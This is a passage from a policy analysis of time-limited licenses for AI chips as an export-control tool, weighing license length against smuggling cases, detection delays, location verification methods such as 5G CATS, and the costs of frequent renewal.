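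No one has tested any of this on AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues cited Intel On Demand, a service that sells licenses to unlock some functions of customers' processors, as an existing commercial example. It shows that customers will accept licensed hardware, but it isn't evidence about smugglers. In theory, short terms should deter thieves, but whether they deter resellers depends mainly on how fast the issuer catches those resellers.

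### What someone could do before the chip stops

The harm a diverted chip can do depends on what it is used for as well as how long it works. A short license term helps a great deal against the training of a leading AI model, because training takes an enormous amount of computation. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (O'Gara et al.). An H100 that averages 40 percent of its peak does about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day, so reaching that threshold takes about 2.9 million chip-days.

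Thieves with one-year licenses would need about 7,900 stolen H100s to do that. With 90-day licenses they would need 32,000, with 30-day licenses 96,000, and with seven-day licenses more than 400,000. A theft of 7,900 chips is hard to imagine, and one of 400,000 is much harder. However, a reseller who could renew licenses for a year would need only about 7,800 chips, even with seven-day licenses.

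The thieves wouldn't have to take all the chips at once. Developers save their progress during training, so when a chip's license lapses, the run can continue on other chips. Its speed then depends on how many diverted chips are working at any one time, which is the number diverted per week multiplied by the number of weeks each one works. If a gang stole 100 H100s a week, it would have up to 100 running under seven-day licenses and about 1,300 under 90-day licenses. Even the larger group would need more than six years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A reseller who diverted 100 a week with a one-year refusal lag would build up to about 5,300 working chips under seven-day licenses and 6,500 under 90-day ones. Once built up, the smaller group would need about 18 months to reach the same total and the larger about 15. The shorter term would therefore give a useful delay of three months,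 but it would not stop the reseller's customer from finishing the project.

Running an existing model takes much less time than training one. Ornn calculated that an H100 at full use can run gpt-oss-120b, an AI model that anyone can download, for $0.27 of rent per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). At a rent of about $3 an hour, that implies roughly 11 million tokens an hour, or more than 250 million a day. A stolen server with eight such chips and a one-day license could therefore generate about two billion tokens before the license expired, enough for a large batch of fraudulent messages or many attempts to break into computer systems.

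Some misuse works only if it continues. A government monitoring its population needs computing power every day, so a lapsed license would end the surveillance unless the government had a steady supply of replacement chips. A one-off cyberattack needs chips only until it succeeds, and no practical license term would prevent it. The attacker might not use diverted chips anyway, since eight H100s rent for about $3,800 a week on the open market.

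## How fast chips are diverted and how long detection takes

The closest available guide to the refusal lag is how long companies and governments have taken to catch smugglers under export controls. The date of public charges is a poor measure of detection time, because investigators may know about a scheme long before they announce it.

### Three cases with dates

In October 2023, a man acting for a Thai company ordered 750 servers from a California hardware company for about $170 million. Six hundred of them contained chips that needed a license for export to China, and he signed a certificate that these servers weren't going there. Prosecutors allege that they were going to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's March 2026 press release, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

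The seller became suspicious in January 2024, when the man asked it to add two associates to an email thread about an upcoming compliance review. One associate's company was in China, and nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. In early February, the chipmaker tried but could not verify the Thai customer. The sale fell through, as did a second attempt that April in another Thai company's name. Prosecutors filed charges in March 2026, about 26 months after the seller's first doubts. An issuer that heard of those doubts could have refused licenses two years before the charges.

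The checks came too late in the largest case, which involves Super Micro, a California server maker named in The Standard's *US charges 3 people tied to Super Micro Computer*. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that a Super Micro co-founder and two other men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. They say that the buyer claimed to be the end user, and that after delivery a logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.

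At least $510 million worth of servers allegedly took this route between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the AI research group Epoch AI, estimates that the full $2.5 billion corresponds to about 80,000 chips. At the same average price and with the same mix of models, $510 million would buy about 16,000 chips, with the computing power of about 29,000 H100s. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, they could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the old US reporting threshold for AI training, in about 100 days.

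Super Micro audited the buyer in August 2025. By then, prosecutors say, the real servers were in China and the conspirators had set out thousands of non-working replicas for the auditors. They later staged some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded one of the defendants and a broker preparing them, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers. MLex's *US charges 3 people with unlawfully diverting US AI tech to China* (2026) dates the charges to March 19, 2026. Commerce had put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the charges, according to Epoch AI. The date of that hold would be the best measure of how long detection took, but the prosecutors' summary doesn't give it.

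The third case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, a few weeks after the United States blocked sales of advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, according to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026). It then raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips.

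The US government's *Joint Statement From Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives a timeline of the Megaspeed case. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. US agents and Singaporean officials carried out an on-site check the same month, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) dates to June 24. Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed stopped between five and eighteen months after the investigation began, depending on when in 2024 it started.

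McGuire wrote that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers even after that. A license issuer could face the same problem if it refused to renew a company's licenses while the company's chips were registered to someone else.

Accounts of what happened next differ. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that Commerce stopped its inquiry after the lawyer intervened. Senator Maria Cantwell said Commerce suspended it because the Justice Department had asked for the case. She also accused Commerce of delaying restrictions despite warnings from other agencies. Megaspeed says it cooperated with inspections and hired a law firm to review its compliance.

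On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a defendant, Shuwei Shao, to the Super Micro case. They allege that the conspirators diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice (2026), in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*). Shao allegedly financed server purchases for Megaspeed, helped coordinate shipments to China and hid the real customers behind companies he controlled (Scribner (2026), in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). No court has ruled on these claims.

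| | Thai order | Super Micro | Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order or first dealings | October 2023 | 2024 | November 2023 |
| Alleged diversion | None | At least late April to mid-May 2025 | No dates given |
| First known suspicion | January 2024 | No date given | 2024 |
| First known check | February 2024 | August 2025 | June 2025 |
| Seller stops supply | Sale never completed | No date given | June 2025 (Nvidia only) |
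| First charges | March 2026 | March 2026 | December 2026 (alleged financier) |

How soon an issuer could have acted depends on how much proof it would need. Refusing all of Megaspeed's renewals on the first suspicion in 2024 would have cut the lag by at least five months, but it would also have stopped every chip that was where it should be. Nvidia later counted the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. An issuer that expected to be sued over a mistake of that size would probably wait for better evidence.

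Even late detection would have some effect under licensing. In the Super Micro case, an issuer could have refused to renew licenses for up to $2.5 billion worth of servers, including those already in China, whereas a hold on shipments affects only servers that haven't shipped.

### What the Senate hearing added

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. He said he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). This was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

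According to McGuire, Huang also told senators that he probably became aware of possible smuggling around 2025. Journalists had published detailed accounts of it in mid-2024. In his prepared remarks, Huang said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). If Nvidia were the issuer, its refusal lag would depend on how quickly such reports reached the people who approve renewals and whether those people believed them. US officials have reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers (Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*).

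Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but the hearing left this number, the most important one, unknown. McGuire called Huang's answers "evasive and noncommittal." It also remains unclear what Nvidia knew about Megaspeed before June 2025. More may come out, since the committee's chairman said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senators also raised the possibility of subpoenaing Nvidia's board.

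### How many chips smugglers have moved

The most prominent recent estimate is that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. It appears in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published in October by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. Tavenner attributed the figure only to "one estimate," but it is close to Epoch AI's median of 466,000 chips for the same two years, which has a 90 percent range of 211,000 to almost 1.1 million.

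Another candidate is the newsletter ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000, which is numerically closer but is in H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power that counts a newer chip as more than one H100. ChinaTalk estimated the number of actual chips at 378,000. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways and combined them, giving more weight to the first.

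1. It added up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, about 157,000 chips in all. It reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled it up to allow for schemes that nobody has exposed.
2. It multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, with sales ranging from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who smuggle chips in without going through the market.

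The weakest input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumed a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent. It chose the median partly because 25 percent is the detection rate for tax evasion, but the rate for chip smuggling could easily be different. The 157,000 known chips would imply a total of 314,000 if half of all smuggled chips went undetected, and about 1.6 million if 90 percent did.

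The second method only partly supports the first, since both rely on some of the same news reports. It also builds on an earlier model from CNAS (2025), which estimated the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with roughly $3 billion of smuggling, though it doesn't show which servers contained restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched for individual diverted shipments and identified only 50, worth about $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

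The choice of license term depends as much on the kind of smuggler as on the number of chips smuggled. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips in Epoch AI's list, or 83 percent. The Megaspeed share is uncertain because it is the difference between the 136,000 GPUs the company reportedly imported and the 86,000 Nvidia counted, and chips in storage or in transit might explain part of that gap. But in both cases the buyer looked legitimate and could have applied for renewals. A short term works best against burglars, who account for little of the known trade.

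### How quickly smuggled chips change hands

Smugglers responded within a few months to the tighter export controls of October 2023. Allen told a House committee in *Written Testimony* that there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia chip smuggling before then, but that industry sources described large H100 smuggling operations by early 2024. By mid-2024, The Information had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

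The buyer on paper is often a shell company set up to pass the chips along, and creating one can take little work. When one defendant in the Thai case told the others that the seller wanted details of the company's customers and revenue, another replied that he had faked them weeks earlier. In a later draft message, new partners were invited to act as a "pass through" for Chinese customers and promised "millions of dollars in profits per order."

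Inside China, brokers can work fairly openly because selling the chips isn't illegal there. In mid-2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found almost 100 stores claiming to sell them, according to Epoch AI. One vendor described orders of 200 to 300 chips, and another described an order for 2,000. CNAS found that online listings for loose GPUs advertised an average stock of about 400, though it cautioned that sellers' figures were probably unreliable.

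The largest operations move thousands of chips in weeks. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips reached China between April and July 2025, with one reseller, Gate of the Era, handling almost $400 million of that. Bloomberg described a slower route through an Indian pharmaceutical company, which moved more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million to Russia over six months (AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

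If the alleged Super Micro shipments took three weeks, they averaged more than 5,000 chips a week. At that pace, a reseller could ship about 70,000 chips before the first license came up for renewal if licenses lasted 90 days, but only about 5,000 if they lasted seven. Shorter licenses could therefore expose a very fast scheme earlier, but only if chips in China would fail a check made at renewal.

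Smuggled chips usually sell for well above list price. Epoch AI put the markup at 50 to 100 percent over what the server maker charges. In one case, a broker resold about $50 million worth of chips for $103 million. In another, $180 million worth of chips sold for $230 million, a markup of 28 percent.

Those prices make sense only if the buyer expects long use or has no lawful alternative. An H100 with a $30,000 list price would cost $45,000 to $60,000 at the usual markup. At the October 2026 rent of $2.82 an hour, the buyer would need 22 to 29 months of constant use before buying became cheaper than renting. Most of these deals were made when rents were higher, so the buyers probably expected to recover their money sooner. Even so, few would have paid double for a chip that might stop within a year. The reseller, however, is paid as soon as the chip changes hands.

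### Why inspections miss diverted chips

The Commerce Department learns about diversion from trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from companies, voluntary disclosures and visits to buyers overseas, according to Jacob Feldgoise of CSET in Tavenner's interview. The US government has also hidden trackers in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters story cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

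The department's capacity for visits is limited. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) contrasts the hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips in recent cases with the much smaller budget of the agency that polices them. The official Megaspeed timeline lists one on-site check, at least five months after the investigation opened, at a company that had reportedly imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware.

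A single visit can be enough to detect missing chips if the inspector checks a random sample from the purchase records. Suppose 37 percent of a company's chips are missing, as the Megaspeed figures would imply if every uncounted GPU were gone. A sample of ten chips would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one that was missing. If only one percent were missing, the inspector would need to check about 300 chips for a 95 percent chance of picking a missing one.

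This assumes that the owner can't pass off one chip as another. But smugglers who knew that an inspection was coming have copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other machines, according to reporting by The Information that Allen quoted. The Super Micro defendants allegedly did much the same with replicas that couldn't compute. Checking serial numbers on the outside of a machine would miss both tricks. Inspectors could instead have each chip sign a random message with a secret key stored inside it, which would be much harder to fake.

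Inspections also show only where the chips are that day, and the owner could dismantle the servers the following week. One broker's $120 million order was large enough to require a visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed, but Epoch AI counts all 2,400 chips in the order as diverted.

Journalists have sometimes been faster than officials. The Financial Times published its account in July 2025, within about three months of the first sales it described. But an issuer needs device IDs to know which chips to refuse, and news stories about brokers rarely include them. Trade data has the same limitation and takes longer to reveal diversion. Epoch AI published its analysis of the Malaysian gap in September 2026, more than eight months after the last shipments it covered.

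Asian governments have stepped up their own investigations. According to *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* (Tom's Hardware), a Chinese national faces charges over 917 smuggled servers, and Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted GPUs. The audit should help establish how many are missing, but it comes well over a year after the first on-site check.

### Observed delays compared with license terms

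The next table shows the longest a chip could run from the start of each dated interval, under four license terms, if the issuer stopped renewing at the end of the interval. It assumes no stored licenses and no grace period. The figures are illustrative, since neither case involved an issuer.

| Observed interval | Length in days | 7-day term | 30-day term | 90-day term | 365-day term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
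| Super Micro: spring 2025 shipments to August 2025 audit | About 100 | 107 | 130 | 190 | 465 |
| Super Micro: same shipments to first charges | About 320 | 327 | 350 | 410 | 685 |
| Megaspeed: start of US investigation to Nvidia's "no sell" listing | 150–550 | 157–557 | 180–580 | 240–640 | 515–915 |
| Megaspeed: Nvidia certification to "no sell" listing | About 580 | 587 | 610 | 670 | 945 |

The first row is optimistic because it assumes that the audit exposed the replicas. The second row is a maximum for those shipments, since Commerce acted against the buyer before the charges. The third row counts from suspicion rather than diversion, so any chip already diverted by then would have run for longer. The last row would apply to a chip that went missing as soon as Megaspeed received its certification.

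Replacing yearly licenses with 90-day ones would cut the maximum by 59 percent in the first row and 29 percent in the last. Shortening licenses from 90 days to 30 would cut it by 32 percent in the first row and 9 percent in the last, and shortening them from 30 days to seven would cut it by 18 percent and 4 percent.

These intervals are probably shorter than is typical, because they cover only detected schemes and some schemes may never be detected. The bias is worse for recent schemes, since one that began in 2025 and takes three years to discover won't appear in the record until 2028.

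Diverted chips that are never detected could matter more than the length of the license. Suppose an issuer catches a quarter of diverted chips after one year, never catches the rest, and each chip lasts five years. The average diverted chip could then run for up to 1,552 days with yearly licenses and 1,463 days with weekly ones, a reduction of 6 percent. If the issuer kept yearly licenses but caught half the chips, the average would fall to 1,278 days, a reduction about three times as large.

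## What each renewal must check

A data center can renew its licenses every day without anyone learning where its chips are. If the issuer's server checks only that the buyer's account is in good standing, the issuer learns no more from 365 daily renewals of a secretly resold chip than from one yearly renewal.

If inspectors later discover that the chip is missing, daily licenses let the issuer respond about two weeks sooner on average than 30-day licenses would, but they don't help inspectors discover it any sooner.

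### How repeated checks add up

A shorter term speeds up detection if every renewal includes a check that might expose the diversion. Let p be the probability that a given check exposes it, and suppose for now that the checks are independent. Suppose also that owners renew at expiry, that the issuer refuses renewal as soon as a check exposes the diversion, and that there are no stored licenses or grace period.

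A chip diverted at a random moment has an average of D/2 left before its next renewal. The number of renewals it takes to catch the chip, counting the successful one, averages 1/p, just as it takes an average of six rolls to get a particular number on a die. Every renewal except the last gives the chip another D days. Therefore:

mean use after diversion = D/2 + (1/p − 1) × D = D × (1/p − 1/2).

If each check has a 10% chance of catching a diverted chip (p = 0.1), the chip runs for an average of 285 days under 30-day licenses and about 67 days under 7-day licenses. About one in ten diverted chips would pass the first 22 checks, which take almost two years with 30-day licenses and five months with 7-day licenses.

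Better checks can achieve more than shorter terms. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the average under 30-day licenses falls to 45 days, which is shorter than the average under weekly licenses when p is 0.1.

The weekly schedule also requires more than four times as many checks. If the issuer can't do that many and instead spreads the same number as before over the weekly renewals, p falls from 0.1 to about 0.023. The average is then 297 days, slightly longer than under the 30-day licenses.

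### When one deception keeps working

Checks are rarely independent in practice, because a trick that works once may work every time. Suppose half of all smugglers have a trick that never fails and the other half always fail their first check. The first renewal then has a 0.5 chance of exposing a randomly chosen smuggler. If every later check also had an independent 0.5 chance of exposing that smuggler, the average use would be 45 days with 30-day licenses and 10.5 days with weekly ones. But the half with the trick can use their chips until they wear out. If chips last five years, the average use is 921 days with 30-day licenses and 915 days with weekly ones, so weekly licenses shorten it by only six days.

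Some of the Super Micro replicas, for example, were allegedly used for two inspections. A stolen cryptographic key could work for even longer. Tee and Happel warned in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the key it uses to identify itself. A computer at the approved site could then use the key to pose as the missing chip at every renewal. Tee and Happel instead propose recognizing each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware, which are harder to copy than a key. Their method correctly re-identified up to 100 percent of GPUs, though only in small tests.

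Frequent checks may still make a reusable trick more expensive, because the smuggler has to keep the false site or the stolen key working. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that such costs could deter some smuggling but that nobody can know how much.

Physical inspections could catch a smuggler who uses a stolen key to pass electronic checks repeatedly but can't produce the chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends combining the two, with cheap electronic checks running continuously and inspectors visiting sites that are risky or where something looks wrong.

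### Declarations and attestations

Four kinds of evidence could accompany a renewal.

| Check | Evidence gained | Feasible frequency | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's declaration | The owner's account of where the chips are and who uses them | Every renewal, if automated | Lies, forged documents, outdated records |
| Attestation | A device with the chip's secret key answered, with approved firmware | Every renewal | Stolen keys; no evidence of location |
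| Location verification | The key was within some distance of a known server | Every renewal, or many times a day | Relayed replies, compromised servers, slow networks |
| Random physical inspection | The sampled chips were on site that day | Occasional, mainly at risky sites | Replicas, gaps outside the sample, outdated records |

Repeating a declaration at each renewal takes little effort, even for an owner who is lying. Avellar and Grunewald suggested tracing a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping records and warehouse logs, and thought language models could do much of the reading. They still rated document checks as low in effectiveness, since a capable smuggler can forge the documents or hide behind other companies. According to Newsroom America, the Chip Security Act as drafted would nevertheless accept a company's own statements as one way to track its chips.

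Declarations are more useful as a record to check against other evidence. The Bureau of Industry and Security already requires one group of preapproved foreign data centers to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. An issuer could ask for the same information at each renewal and give it to inspectors, who otherwise might not know which chips should be at a site.

Attestation prevents an owner from getting a license for a chip that no longer exists or runs altered firmware. The issuer sends a random message, and the chip signs it with a key that should never leave the hardware. This is quick enough that it could be done even with daily renewals. But a genuine chip's signature is equally valid in a forbidden country and at the approved site. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *5G CATS* that Nvidia's current attestation service confirms a chip's firmware and security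 mode but not its location.

Critics have also faulted Nvidia's monitoring software because it runs under the owner's control, so the owner can switch it off. An issuer could largely solve that problem by refusing to renew any chip that stops reporting. False reports would remain a concern, and someone would have to act on the suspicious ones. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Nvidia, which has a new tracking requirement for foreign neoclouds, is appointing a compliance chief who will report to Huang and the board.

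### Locating a chip by its reply time

Ping-based location verification adds timing to attestation. A landmark server (a trusted server at a known location) sends the chip a random challenge and times the signed reply. Light travels about 200 km through optical fiber in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip corresponds to at most 100 km of distance. If a reply arrives over fiber in five milliseconds, the key that signed it was within 500 km of the server.

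Reply times vary even when a chip is where it should be, because each reply passes through the computer's operating system, its network card and the internet, any of which can slow it down. Suppose a chip usually replies in five milliseconds, but the issuer accepts anything up to 20 so that delays don't cause it to reject legitimate chips. A smuggler with a fast private line could use the spare 15 milliseconds to hide up to 1,500 km of extra distance. Avellar and Grunewald also noted that an attacker could take over a landmark server and fake the measurements. They proposed registering each chip at a specific site and placing more servers near countries with a high risk of diversion.

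*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated this kind of tracking as relatively imprecise but highly feasible within two to four years. A year later, Avellar and Grunewald listed it among methods that could be ready in about one year. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, reportedly starting with Blackwell chips. The estimated cost is less than $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Spread over a million chips, the servers would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip per year, however often the licenses expire.

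CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares this approach with other ways to locate exported chips. They required methods to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only ping-based checks and physical inspections currently meet all four criteria. Video inspections, inspections by mail, inventory software, satellite positioning and methods that infer location from a chip's network connections fell short on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

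The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips the two remaining methods would detect per dollar. Physical inspections never detected more than ping-based checks. A summary on CSET's *export controls* page recommends a ping-based system with a small number of physical inspections. The simulations are good evidence about relative cost, but they can't establish how often real smugglers would beat the timing test. Feldgoise himself said that ping-based checks have serious limitations.

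Timing checks would miss diversion during shipping or storage, because a chip can't reply while it is in a box. Licensing makes this less serious, since the chip would have to pass a check to get another license.

Remote use is a harder problem. If a data center in an approved country secretly rents its chips to a forbidden customer, the chips will pass every location check because they haven't moved. In the formula, p is zero, so no license term is short enough to help. Avellar and Grunewald suggested auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer, and rated such audits as moderately effective.

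### How many chips an inspector needs to see

Suppose the owner of a site with 10,000 licensed chips has diverted 200 of them, or 2 percent. An inspector picks 150 device IDs at random and asks to see those chips. Each chip has a 98 percent chance of still being there, so the chance that all 150 are there is 0.98<sup>150</sup>, or about 5 percent. The inspector therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. The same sample would work almost equally well at a site with 100,000 chips, as long as 2 percent were missing.

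However, each diverted chip has only a 1.5 percent chance of being in the sample, so the inspector would find about three of the 200 missing chips on average. If the issuer refused to renew only those three, the other 197 would keep running. The issuer would therefore have to respond to an unexplained gap by counting every chip at the site, and perhaps withhold renewals until the count was finished.

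If the owner has replaced half of the missing chips with replicas that fool the inspector, the chance that a sample reveals a gap falls from 95 percent to 78 percent. If the owner has replaced all of them with such replicas, the chance is zero, however large the sample. Avellar and Grunewald advised inspectors to test that the equipment works, check the labels for tampering, and confirm the identity of everyone they meet. In the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

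Honest sites can also fail a check because they replace broken chips. A study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing center found that about 0.45 percent needed physical replacement each year. At that rate, if a site's records were a year out of date, a sample of 150 would have about a 49 percent chance of including at least one chip that had since been replaced. An issuer that treated every discrepancy as smuggling would wrongly punish many lawful owners. Frequent declarations would help, since owners could report each replacement at the next renewal.

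Inspections also need to be random or at very short notice, as Rehman argued, because otherwise the owner can rearrange the site beforehand. Inspecting sites at every renewal would take too much labor. Avellar and Grunewald thought inspections were best kept for high-risk exports, and warned that the Bureau of Industry and Security would still be short of resources even with the $450 million the Trump administration requested for 2027. They would let accredited private auditors do some of the work, but no accreditation system exists yet.

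A cheaper option is a random return request, which would give an owner 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. If the issuer recalled 50 chips a year from the same 10,000-chip site, about as many as the site would normally replace, it would have a 64 percent chance of selecting at least one of the missing chips.

Avellar and Grunewald rated return requests as highly effective, while the CSET researchers rejected inspections by mail as insecure. Embassy staff would have to recognize replicas and swapped serial numbers, and two days may be long enough to fly a chip back from a neighboring country. Return requests therefore seem more useful for triggering an investigation than for deciding on a renewal.

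### 5G CATS and licenses that depend on a location check

Most proposals separate location verification from licensing and leave a person or company to decide what to do about a failed check. In 5G CATS, a design from Texas A&M University, passing the location check produces the next license. Rajaraman and colleagues call these short operating licenses "leases."

The design puts a 5G radio, a cryptographic engine and a lock inside the same package as the GPU. A licensed carrier runs a private 5G base station at each approved site so that the chip's owner can't control it.

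1. At a random time, the issuer sends a challenge to the chip through the base station.
2. The chip returns an encrypted reply with its own identity and that of the base station.
3. The issuer verifies the encryption, a message number that prevents the reuse of old replies, and the reply time. It also compares the base station with the carrier's own records.
4. If everything passes, the issuer sends a signed lease with an expiry time.
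5. If anything fails, it sends no lease. The chip stops when its current lease expires and resumes after the next successful check.

The radio link makes reply times more consistent because it avoids the host computer and the public internet. In simulations of a specially configured 5G cell, the gap between the fastest honest reply and the slowest acceptable one was 2.6 milliseconds, enough to hide about 260 km of extra fiber. With ordinary 5G, the gap was 39 milliseconds, enough to hide more than 3,900 km.

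An attacker who moves a chip could relay its messages through fiber to the approved base station. The simulated system rejected 1 percent of checks with a 50 km relay, 27 percent at 150 km, 99 percent at 250 km, and all of them at 300 km or more. A chip moved at least 300 km away can't pass another check, so it runs only until its current lease expires, even if nobody discovers the diversion.

Honest chips sometimes fail too, because the issuer sets the time limit so that 99.9 percent of honest replies pass. At a site with 10,000 honest chips, about ten would fail by chance each round. An earlier design, PowerCATS, permanently erased a chip's key after a failure. When Rajaraman and colleagues replayed their simulated checks, that rule disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 rounds. With leases, none of the 20 stopped for more than one round.

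To catch nearby relays that fail only occasionally, the issuer flags a chip if it misses nine or more of its last 1,000 checks. Rajaraman and colleagues estimated that the chance of a false alarm in a single fixed window of 1,000 checks is about one in a million, assuming that misses are independent. Because the window moves forward with every check, the chance of a false alarm at some point during 1,000 checks is closer to one in 100,000. With hourly checks, a site with 10,000 chips would have one false alarm about every 15 months. A fault in the base station could cause far more, since every chip that depends on it would miss the same checks.

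In the replay, the test flagged none of the 20 honest chips. It flagged 14 of 20 chips using a 50 km relay and all 20 using a 100 km relay. At 100 km, the median chip took 374 checks to flag, which is about 16 days if the issuer checks every hour but more than a year if it checks every day. With a 300 km relay, the test flagged every chip within nine checks.

These results come from a simulation with one chip per base station and no other traffic. Rajaraman and colleagues did not simulate the comparison with the carrier's records, and they acknowledged that twenty runs can't confirm the false-alarm rate. Chips already in use don't have the built-in radio, so the design can only help with future chips. If the carrier uses longer radio time slots, an attacker could hide a relay of up to about 970 km.

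Rajaraman and colleagues left the length of a lease to policymakers. Their tests used one lease per successful check, so each miss could interrupt an honest chip. If a lease lasted for three checks, an honest chip would stop only after three misses in a row, a one-in-a-billion chance if misses are independent. But a chip on a 150 km relay, which fails 27 percent of its checks, would miss three in a row about 2 percent of the time. It would run almost without interruption until the issuer flagged it, probably after about 33 checks. Rajaraman and colleagues also left what happens after a flag to policymakers.

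## The cost of frequent renewal and the risk of outages

Each renewal gives the issuer a chance to catch a diverted chip, but it can also go wrong at a lawful data center. Lawful owners face the routine work of renewing, isolated failures that stop a chip or a site, and issuer outages that block renewals for everyone. Routine work and isolated failures increase roughly in proportion to the number of renewals. An issuer outage does no harm until the first license expires during it, but it can then stop thousands of chips within hours.

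The best evidence on these costs comes from web certificates, which are signed files that let a browser confirm it has reached the real website. A certificate authority issues a certificate after checking that the applicant controls the site's domain name. Once the certificate expires, browsers warn visitors away from the site.

The trouble a failure causes depends on the renewal margin, m, which is how long before expiry the operator normally obtains the next license. Unless otherwise noted, m is a third of the term in the examples below, so a chip with a 30-day license renews when it has ten days left. The examples also assume that each new license replaces the old one. A margin of a third is normal for web certificates. Certbot, a popular program for renewing them, waits until a third of the lifetime is left, or half if the lifetime is under ten days, according to the digital rights group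 EFF.

### Routine work

A chip with daily licenses would renew every 16 hours, or about 548 times a year. With 30-day licenses it would renew about 18 times.

Even the higher number is manageable for software. O'Gara and colleagues asked how an issuer could handle licenses for hundreds of thousands of chips. A million chips on daily licenses would need about 46 million licenses a month, and issuers of web certificates already sign more than that. CertObserver's *When are TLS certificates renewed, and how often after expiration?* counted 316.6 million certificates that expired in May 2026. One nonprofit issuer, Let's Encrypt, had signed about 167 million of them, or 52.6 percent.

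Petrie's 2025 design needs far more signatures because every security block on a chip needs its own license. In one of Petrie's examples, a million chips have 1,000 blocks each, and each block gets two licenses a day. The issuer must then sign two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second. (Over five years, that is 3.65 trillion, a tenth of the total printed in the paper.) With 30-day licenses renewed every 20 days, the rate would be about 580 a second. An ordinary processor core can make tens of thousands of such signatures a second, so even the higher rate is feasible. However, the locked-down hardware that Petrie recommends for storing signing keys is usually slower.

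The main cost of frequent renewal is staff time. If an official spent one minute on each renewal, daily licenses for 100,000 chips would take about 610,000 hours a year, or the full-time work of about 330 people. Licenses lasting 30 days would need about 11 people. With daily licenses, officials could therefore review only the cases that software flags.

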